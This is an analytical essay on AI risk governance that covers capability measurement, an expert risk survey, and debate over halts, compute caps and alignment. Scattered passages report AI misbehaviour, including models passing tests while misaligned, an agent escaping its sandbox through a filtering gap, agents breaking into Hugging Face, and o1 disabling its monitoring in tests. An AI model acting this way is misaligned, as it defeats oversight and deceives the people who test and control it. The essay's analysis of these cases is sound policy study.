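Newman conceded that people cannot objectively measure AI capability, let alone risk. Developers do have one precise measure, loss, which for a language model is roughly how badly it predicts text. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, explain that loss falls in a regular way as developers use bigger models, more data and more compute. But people cannot work out from a model's loss which practical tasks it can do, so testers have to set it problems and mark the answers.

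Unlike tonnes, the resulting scores can't be added together. Nobody can say whether ten more points on a hacking test are worse than ten more on a biology test. Tests also become less useful once models answer nearly every question correctly, because further improvement barely raises their scores. A score can also be too low, because testers may not know how to get the best out of a model, or because a misaligned model might behave well until after its release, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a "treacherous turn".

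Even a perfect capability test would leave out much of what makes a model dangerous. Suppose two companies have identical models. One keeps its model on a guarded server, and the other lets anyone download and alter its copy. Both models get the same score, but the published one is much easier to misuse. The danger also depends on how well potential victims can defend themselves, which no test of the model can measure.

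Capability tests are still useful as alarms, because a developer can add safeguards when a model first solves a certain kind of problem. But a regulator cannot convert a rise in scores into a rise in the probability of catastrophe the way a climate scientist can convert tonnes of carbon dioxide into degrees of warming.

### Thresholds, feedback and cascades

Predicting how harm changes with capability is harder still. Kolt and colleagues draw on complexity theory, which studies systems with many interacting parts, such as insect colonies and financial markets. In these systems, a small change can have a very large effect or almost none.

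Some changes happen suddenly at a threshold, as when water freezes, and some gains in AI ability may happen this way too. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples, although it differed from earlier models mainly in size. Later, OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which previous models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. Some of this suddenness may come from the tests, because when testers mark answers only right or wrong, they can't see progress until a model gets every step right, but a regulator who relies on those tests is still caught by surprise.

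Feedback is another reason. An algorithm's forecast of house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then become data for the next forecast. Errors in AI-written text can pass into the training data of later models. Developers also increasingly use AI models to check the safety of other models, so a flawed checker could let the same flaw through in its successors.

Damage can also spread from one system to another. A power cut can shut down internet equipment, which can then cause more power cuts. AI adds to this problem because many products rely on the same few models, so a defect in one model could affect hospitals, banks and law firms at once. Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems with few outside connections to pose less severe risks. Limiting those connections is therefore another way to reduce risk, and it does not require less capable models.

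Halving future carbon dioxide emissions roughly halves the warming they cause, but if AI causes a catastrophe only above some threshold of capability, limiting capability could prevent the catastrophe or make no difference. A planner can still estimate the average benefit. Suppose loss of control is equally likely to begin at any of ten levels of capability. Stopping at level seven instead of level eight then lowers the probability of disaster from 80% to 70%. But those numbers come entirely from the planner's guess about the threshold, and if nothing went wrong at level seven, the planner still wouldn't know whether level eight would have been safe.

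Kolt and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes act before they have good evidence. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which lockdowns do the most good early, when people know least about the disease. Waiting can multiply the damage, while the cost of early safeguards often grows only in proportion to their number. The argument is strongest for harms that spread from system to system. It supports acting early but doesn't show which measure to choose.

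### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 categories of risk in the MIT database. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

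For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risk, and once assuming governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

The threshold for catastrophe was low. An outcome counted if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm such as a global collapse of democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

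Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
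| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Even with pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. Misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9%.

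These figures are averages of what people believe, not measured frequencies. An average of 21% could mean that everyone said about 21%, or that half said 40% and half said 2%. The experts did disagree sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The intervals show how uncertain the average is, and they overlap, so the order of the top five means little. The panel may have been more worried than other experts because some members nominated themselves. Specialists also often give higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those were for much larger catastrophes that kill at least around 800 million people. The experts answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which might have changed some of their minds.

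Nobody can simply add the risks together, either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they all described the same event. The truth is probably in between, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability.

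When all respondents picked their three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. This is weak evidence that no single measure would remove most of the risk, because the survey asked about kinds of harm, and people can disagree about which harm is worst while agreeing on how to prevent it. Climate scientists might also split their votes among floods, heat and crop failures, even though carbon dioxide drives all three.

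The scenario with mitigations is more relevant because the average severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. But the researchers deliberately described it briefly, so one expert may have imagined stricter testing and another a tax on data centres. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on a single model could reduce several risks at once, since the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. They do not expect such safeguards to fix inequality or the concentration of power, which depend more on how markets work.

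### Which conditions AI meets

AI partly meets the condition that most of the harm depends on one variable. Rising capability contributes to all three routes, but existing models can already support misuse and gradual erosion, and the harm also depends heavily on who uses AI and for what. AI fails the measurement condition because people can test particular abilities but have no common unit of danger. It also fails the condition of predictable response, since more capability probably means more danger but nobody can say how much more.

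Those two failures make it harder to prove that a lever is dominant and to tell how far it has to move. They do not rule out a dominant lever, because a ban on a dangerous technology can work even if nobody knows exactly how dangerous it is.

It is unclear whether people can slow the growth of AI capability enough. Newman expected AI safety to cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace the world's energy system, not counting the benefits people would give up by waiting. But solar power can now be cheaper than coal, and he doubted that safe AI would ever have that kind of advantage over unsafe AI. If he is right, developers will still have a commercial reason to push ahead, and slowing them down will depend on rules that governments are willing to enforce.

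## Judging the candidates for a single AI lever: slower development, limits on compute, solved alignment

People who think a single measure would remove most AI risk usually propose one of three: slowing or halting the development of more capable AI, limiting compute, or solving alignment. The first two are different proposals, even though most plans for a halt would enforce it by controlling computer chips. A government could also slow development by banning certain research, and a limit on chips would not slow it much if researchers learned to do the same work with fewer.

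### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They reason that developers make an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than by writing its goals by hand, and that many different sets of goals could produce the same scores. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who had more surviving children. This left people with a liking for sugar and sex, but they later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

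If a model with slightly wrong goals became far more capable than people, it would have other uses for the energy and materials that people live on, and a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. On this view, it would kill everyone without malice. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but nobody would survive the first failure of a system that could defeat humanity. Developers can practise only on weaker systems, and what they learn has to work the first time on a stronger one.

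If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, other measures are nearly useless without a halt. Tests might show that a model has bad goals, but not how to give it good ones. Protecting a model from theft does not help if it is just as deadly to its owner. One company's caution achieves little if a careless rival finishes a year later, so the halt has to cover every country. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its own citizens would have a selfish reason to keep a treaty, since it would gain nothing by building it first.

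Critics have most reason to doubt the claim that people get only one try. If AI improves gradually, survivable failures may come first, like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A defender of the halt can answer that a fix that works at one level of capability may fail at the next, especially if a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

### What the treaty would ban

Campaigners for a halt have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed parts of its moratorium from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In the most developed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop advancing dangerous capabilities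 but keep using current, safe AI applications. The halt would in principle last only until developers can go further without catastrophic risk.

The treaty would cap the arithmetic anyone may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The two leading members do not trust each other, so Scher and colleagues rely on verification. Inspectors would track where AI chips are and check how they are used, since people can use the same chip to answer customers' questions or to train a more powerful model. Yudkowsky and Soares would set the limits very low. They suggest that nobody own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

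The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as a way to train powerful models on chips too few or too scattered for inspectors to notice. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a better training method can fit in a short document, which is easier to hide than a data centre. A government would also have to decide which mathematics its scientists may not do.

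Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. A treaty would also need some response to countries that refuse to join, and threatening force would risk war. A halt would still leave existing models available for criminals to misuse and for firms to keep deploying across the economy.

### Slowing down instead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without halting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so progress could outrun people's ability to understand the systems. Second, after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei worried that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

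Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, studying alignment on the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now learn from them, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a much longer delay. Its plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

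In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, however, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that it is possible to build it safely. The first two reasons depend on the third. If nobody can build superintelligence safely, it will not bring those benefits, and an authoritarian state that builds it first will not gain from doing so. Amodei's main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, although his doubt about the feasibility of a halt would remain even if they agreed on that.

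On feasibility, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project recommends in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States pause AI research first, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. MIRI's treaty is one of two deals Lifland would accept. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. The pause therefore does not depend on a treaty being achievable, but it would use up some of the American lead.

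In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks slowing down misses the point. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where braking from 90 km/h to 50 km/h is not enough if nobody knows where the edge is. The comparison is fair if the fog never lifts. Amodei expects research to lift it, which would give a slower driver a better chance of seeing the edge in time. Slowing down also means that people spend longer living with each generation of imperfect models, a drawback that Gan (2026) includes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

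### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused its frontier training twice in 2026. The first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The second lasted from 20 September to 1 October. An agent in a training run was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after tightening its security and barring internet access.

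OpenAI paused training and removed a specific danger, much as an airline grounds its planes to replace a faulty part. The pause showed that a leading company can stop training at short notice, but OpenAI did not intend it to slow progress in general.

Anthropic's delay, which no accident had prompted, came closer to a slowdown. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft, and it moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

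Amodei considers a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). One reader replied that outsiders cannot easily tell a real pause from a gap between pretraining runs that would have happened anyway, since a company that has just pretrained one model can spend the following weeks refining it.

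Six weeks matter to a company's competitive position, but Lifland reports a much smaller effect on the danger. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is this short mainly because Anthropic's staff could keep improving their methods in November and December with the models they already had, so the run that starts in January may benefit from discoveries that a November run would have missed.

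A different measure would have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much such a wait would delay superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The other estimates below are Lifland's medians, and those in the second row are for waits of 60 to 90 days.

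| Wait before each new model helps with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays can exceed the wait because the wait applies again to each new model. They are still short, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. A straight line through their two results suggests that a wait would have to last about six months to gain one year. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures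 are.

### Why one company cannot halt AI alone

If one company stopped training for a year, its rivals would continue and several would probably overtake it, and the date when somebody built dangerous AI would barely change. The company would also lose the influence that comes from leading. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy the safety practices of a successful competitor, and thinks this works better when that competitor is in the lead.

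In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley shows how a company could rationally keep building powerful AI while believing that the risk is terrible. Suppose its leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Dropping out alone would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. The same numbers also support a general halt, because the chance of disaster from new models would be close to zero for as long as everyone stopped. The leaders of several companies could therefore each be right to continue and also right to want a law that stopped them all.

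Many of the people who do this work seem to agree. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says intense competitive pressure deters any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but does not ask for an immediate one.

Companies may not be free to agree on a slowdown, because competition law limits deals between rivals, but a government could order one. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could already require American companies to pace their work, and could set this up quickly. Such an order would solve the coordination problem among American companies, but not between the United States and China. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, the United States could not halt for several years without losing it unless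 China joined.

The voluntary pauses of 2026 are weak evidence for or against a general halt. They had little effect on the overall pace of development because rivals kept working and research continued, and a general halt would stop both.

### Why chips are easy to control

AI needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, which makes them hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", with a highly concentrated supply chain. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains how these properties became the basis for much of AI regulation.

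Frontier training takes place in very large, expensive data centres that use a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, inspectors can count them, and a chip being used for one job can't be used for another at the same time. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia, an American company, designed most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them, and only ASML in the Netherlands made the most advanced machines that TSMC needed. A handful of governments could therefore have controlled the whole supply.

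People can also estimate a model's training compute before training begins, with a simple formula:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so this model would fall just below the threshold. The threshold spares small companies from scrutiny and helps regulators choose which models to examine first, but no comparable calculation predicts how dangerous the finished model will be.

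### How better algorithms weaken the lever

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Kembery cites a finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed score at recognising images fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Language models have improved faster. By one estimate, the compute they need for a given performance halves every 8.4 months:

compute needed after *t* months = compute needed today × 2^(−*t*/8.4)

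After five years, the same ability would take about 1/140 of the compute. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 7 × 10²², far below any threshold written for today's frontier. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5.3 to 13 months, so the reduction over five years could be between 25-fold and 2,600-fold. Chips are also getting cheaper. In one projection that Kembery quotes, the cost of training a model of given ability falls by a factor of 1,000 in five years. By 2029, training a model as capable as the best of 2024 would then cost about as much as a family car.

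Progress may have sped up since then. Kembery warned in 2024 that if frontier models learned to automate AI research, they could rapidly reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. By September 2026, Amodei attributed a sharp acceleration since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. If part of that acceleration comes from more efficient methods, a compute cap based on the older rate of progress would become outdated much sooner.

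A government could lower the cap over time. At the older rate, it would have to halve the cap every 8.4 months to hold ability constant, and within several years the cap would restrict universities and ordinary businesses. This is why MIRI's treaty combines a limit on compute with a ban on research. The limit alone would delay AI development, and the ban is meant to stop researchers from shortening that delay by inventing more efficient methods.

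Limiting compute can still be useful as algorithms become more efficient. The companies with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms, so a limit would still hold back the most capable models even while weaker ones became cheap. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, so a shortage of chips should slow the discovery of better algorithms. Lifland favours capping the compute that companies may spend on AI research over Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. Such a cap would apply to thousands of small experiments as well as the final training run, and officials would not have to judge whether a particular model was safe.

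Limits on compute strongly affect how soon the most capable systems arrive, but they do little to stop people misusing ordinary systems afterwards. An attacker who already has a copy of a dangerous model needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. Kembery also warns that small models, models that anyone can download, and training spread across many locations could all escape rules designed for large data centres.

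### What solved alignment would leave unsolved

The best argument for concentrating on alignment is that solving it would remove the danger without giving up the benefits. If developers could reliably make a superintelligent system do what they intend, preventing a takeover would not require halting development. The system could then help with other risks by repairing software before criminals attacked it, designing vaccines and checking whether countries were keeping a treaty. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

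Aligned systems could also do safety research, so early success in alignment might lead to further progress. A halt has no such effect, because it has to be maintained every year and achieves little in itself once it ends.

Some severe risks would remain even if a company published a perfect method for aligning AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts severe AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to the kind of remedy they need. Mistakes differ from misalignment because the AI does not realise what its actions will lead to. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

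The perfect method would eliminate only misalignment. It could make misuse worse, because a terrorist who trained or altered a model could use the same method to make it faithfully serve terrorist aims. The company could teach its own models to refuse dangerous requests, which Shah and colleagues recommend along with monitoring users and restricting access. But those measures protect only models the company still controls, and a rival might not adopt them.

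Conflict would also remain if alignment were solved. Two hostile governments could each have an AI system that did exactly what its generals wanted, which might make a war between them more destructive. Alignment might reduce the risk of accidental war, since neither government's weapons would act without orders. But it could also encourage racing, because a government that no longer feared its own AI would have one less reason to hold back.

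Solved alignment could be most dangerous in the hands of a small group that wants power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refuse orders or change sides. Obedient AI systems could do the same work without refusing or defecting. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought a catastrophe from centralised power was about as likely as one from misalignment.

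Alignment could also be defined more broadly, as building AI systems that share the interests of humanity as a whole. Such systems would refuse to help terrorists, aggressors or dictators, so this kind of alignment would remove much more of the risk. But achieving it would take more than technical work. People would have to settle whose interests count and what to do when they conflict. They would also have to persuade every capable developer to build such a system instead of one that obeys its owner, which is nearly as hard a political problem as halting AI development.

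It is also unclear how anyone would know that alignment was solved, since a misaligned model can do well on tests. Current techniques share some weaknesses, so agreement between several of them is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland does not believe researchers are only a year or two from aligning superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI help.

### How the three candidates score

None of the three meets all four of the conditions that carbon dioxide mostly meets.

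| Condition | Slowing or halting | Limiting compute | Solving alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the harm runs through it | Yes, if most of the risk comes from models nobody has built yet | Partly, since existing and small models need little compute | No, because misuse, conflict and concentrated power remain |
| People can measure it | Partly, since inspectors can see training runs more easily than research | Yes | No |
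| The harm responds predictably | A halt stops new dangers, but the benefit of a slowdown is unclear | Less each year, as algorithms improve | Probably for loss of control, unpredictably for other harms |
| People can move it far enough | Unproven, since the 2026 pauses were short and covered one company at a time | Physically yes, politically unproven | Unknown |

Of the three candidates, compute comes closest to carbon dioxide in how easily it can be counted. But a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about as much warming in one decade as in the next, while a unit of compute produces more capable AI every year. Compute therefore makes more sense as a way to slow development than as the variable that determines the danger. Alignment is necessary for safety if anyone builds superintelligence, but not sufficient.

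A halt is the only candidate that could remove most of the risk regardless of what else people did. It is a dominant lever if most of the danger comes from future systems and safeguards cannot make those systems safe in time. The second condition is more disputed.

### How likely is catastrophe with good safeguards?

Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if development continues with few safeguards, and *p* the chance if it continues with good ones. Good safeguards then remove a share of the risk equal to 1 − *p*/*r*. If *r* is 50% and *p* is 45%, they remove only a tenth of the risk, and a halt is the one measure that could remove most of the rest. If *p* is instead 2%, safeguards such as testing, security and alignment together remove 96% of the risk. A halt might still help, but it would no longer be needed to remove most of the risk.

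People in this debate disagree widely about *p*. Yudkowsky and Soares put it close to 100% once anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks getting them that low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Amodei has a commercial interest in continuing, but that does not make his argument wrong. All of these estimates are judgements, not measurements.

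The value of *p* also determines how long a halt can be justified. Assume that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that a halt gives researchers time to prevent it. If *p* is 2%, the halt saves 160 million lives on average. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AI would otherwise have prevented half of those deaths, a halt of more than about five years would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If *p* is 45%, the halt saves 3.6 billion lives on average, which would justify a delay of more than a century. In both cases, the argument for a halt is stronger if one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, and weaker if one doubts that a halt would hold.

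People disagree about *p* partly because they disagree about whether safety methods that work on one generation of models will work on the next. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not suddenly become much more capable without a similar jump in compute or research effort. If they are right, developers can test their safeguards on each generation and correct them before the stakes rise much further. Yudkowsky and Soares think this approach fails at the most important step, from systems that people can stop to systems they cannot, however small the earlier steps are.

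Evidence on the narrower question is starting to accumulate because companies now release several generations of models a year. There would be reason to lower *p* if methods that removed deception in one model kept working in its successors with little change, and to raise it if each generation kept finding new ways around its safeguards, as OpenAI's agent did in September. Neither pattern would show how a system behaves once nobody can stop it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, so the company's position depends on how it reads this evidence.

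## Deciding whether AI risk is a wicked problem

Planners call a problem "wicked" when people cannot agree on what it is and have no decisive test of a solution. Someone who fears an AI takeover and someone who fears mass unemployment could agree on all the evidence about safeguards and still want different policies, because they want the safeguards for different purposes. Several writers have applied the term to AI, but it does not follow from the term that no single measure could remove most of the risk.

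### Where the idea came from

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two design theorists who worked on urban planning, set out the idea of wicked problems in 1973. According to *De lömska lömska problemen* ("The wicked, wicked problems") by Arrhenius and Roussos (2025), they were reacting against American planners of the 1960s, many of whom hoped to run public policy much as engineers design machines. These planners would define the goals, list the options, forecast the results of each, choose the best and correct errors as data came in. Rittel and Webber thought this could not work because social science was too weak to make the forecasts and the public did not agree on the goals.

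They called the problems that suited this method "tame", though tame problems could still be hard. A proof may take centuries to find, but mathematicians can tell when they have one. Street crime, by contrast, was "wicked", because people could blame it on too few police, too many guns or too few opportunities, and each explanation pointed to a different remedy.

The term "wicked problem" has become very popular. Arrhenius and Roussos found about 2,000 articles with "wicked problems" in the title and more than 90,000 that use the phrase in the text.

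### The ten properties

Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. The table applies them to AI risk as a whole and to one narrow part of it, securing model weights. Weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Property | AI risk as a whole | Securing model weights |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation: people cannot agree on what the problem is | Yes. Some people mean a takeover, others misuse or concentrated power | Mostly no. The aim is to stop anyone copying the weights without permission |
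| No stopping rule: nothing tells planners that they have finished | Yes. People have not agreed how low the risk must be, and each new model raises the question again | Partly. Attackers improve, but a company can aim to withstand a particular kind of attacker |
| Solutions are good or bad, not true or false: judging them takes values as well as facts | Yes. People weigh medical benefits against the risk of disaster differently | Partly. Theft is a matter of fact, but how much to spend on preventing it is a judgement |
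| No immediate or final test of a solution | Yes. A model may behave well until after its release, and a law may have side effects for decades | Partly. Hired hackers can attack the defences, but a better team might succeed where they failed |
| Every solution is a "one-shot operation": people cannot undo it, so they cannot learn by trial and error | Partly. Legislators can repeal a reporting rule, but nobody could reverse a takeover | Partly. Engineers can replace a weak defence, but they cannot recall a stolen copy |
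| No complete list of possible solutions | Yes | Yes, though engineers have a stock of standard measures |
| Essentially unique: lessons from other problems may not apply | Partly. Superintelligence has no precedent, but governments have dealt with other technologies that criminals misuse | No. Banks and armies also guard valuable secrets |
| A symptom of another problem | Yes. Competition between companies and between states drives much of the risk | Partly. Rivalry encourages theft, but a company can secure its weights without ending the rivalry |
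| Several possible explanations, each with its own remedy | Yes. People who blame careless companies want regulation, and people who blame immature science want research | Mostly no. Investigators can look for the particular weakness that a thief used |
| The planner has no right to be wrong: planners answer for the harm their mistakes cause | Yes | Yes. A theft could give criminals a dangerous model |

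By these verdicts, AI risk clearly has eight of the ten properties, while securing weights clearly has two. A wicked problem can therefore contain parts that are much closer to tame.

Whether a problem is tame or wicked depends on more than whether it is technical or social. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examines climate change, genetically modified foods and fracking, and argues that any policy problem can become wicked, however much scientific information people have. This could also happen with policy on model weights. A company that wants to keep its weights secret has a fairly tame problem, but a government deciding whether every company must do so has a more wicked one, because some developers publish their weights on purpose and many people benefit from using them.

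### Which of Doker's verdicts hold up

*The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, has all ten properties of a wicked problem. The case is much stronger for some properties than for others.

One of Doker's stronger arguments is that developers who want AI to follow human values have to decide whose values to use. In the Moral Machine experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The answers varied by region, for example in how strongly people favoured the young over the old, and engineering could not show which answer was right. Doker also makes a good case that how people explain the problem determines which remedies they favour. Someone who sees AGI mainly as a threat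 to jobs will want different policies from someone who sees it as a contest for global power.

Other assessments describe the technology when they should describe the policy problem. Doker argues that AGI has no stopping rule because it might keep improving itself and resist being switched off. The evidence includes tests in which OpenAI's o1 model, under instructions to achieve its goal at all costs, tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of cases. That is a reason to worry about control, but Rittel and Webber used "no stopping rule" to mean that planners cannot tell when they have finished. Viruses can keep mutating indefinitely, yet health officials could still tell when they had eradicated smallpox.

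Doker argues that AGI has no definitive formulation, one of the properties of a wicked problem, largely by showing how hard it is to define intelligence. But a government can limit the size of training runs without defining intelligence. People's disagreement about which harms matter most is better evidence for this property.

The weakest argument concerns one-shot solutions. Doker's main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages on Twitter in 2016 after users fed it racist ones. Microsoft soon shut it down, so the mistake was correctable. Doker then asks readers to imagine an AGI version that resists shutdown. Such a failure might be irreversible, but only if the resistance succeeded, which is the point in dispute. Doker also argues that the European Union's decision to leave AGI out of its AI Act has lasting effects, because other countries imitate EU law,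 as a Turkish bill did in 2024. Imitation makes an omission harder to correct, but legislatures can still amend their laws.

### The four marks of a super wicked problem

*Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) suggests that Rittel and Webber's description of wicked problems arguably fits most policy problems. It proposes four more features to identify a harder class, with climate change as the prototype. AI risk has most of these features, though not always in the same form.

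*Time is running out.* Levin and colleagues contrast climate change with American health insurance. Supporters of universal coverage lost in 1993 and tried again under Barack Obama. Climate campaigners cannot count on another chance, because the damage builds up while they wait. The same is true of losing control of AI if developers might soon build a system that nobody can stop. It is less true of unemployment caused by AI, since a government that acts late can still support the people who lost their jobs.

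*Those trying to end the problem also cause it.* Nearly everyone who campaigns against climate change also emits carbon dioxide. In AI, the overlap is concentrated in a few companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build frontier models and study how to control them. Regulators therefore have fewer organisations to restrain, but they depend on those organisations for much of what they know about the models.

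*No central authority exists.* The UN's scientific panel on AI can assess evidence but cannot order anyone to act. But the American and Chinese governments have authority over almost all the leading developers. If they agreed, they could do more about frontier AI than any two governments could do about greenhouse gas emissions.

*Policies discount the future irrationally.* Levin and colleagues compare governments with smokers who know the dangers but choose the immediate pleasure. They call climate policy irrational because almost no country's policy matches the scientific evidence on what avoiding dangerous warming would take. This feature fits AI least well, because scientists have no comparable agreement on how much AI development is too much. Also, a company that keeps racing may not be short-sighted, since stopping alone might achieve very little.

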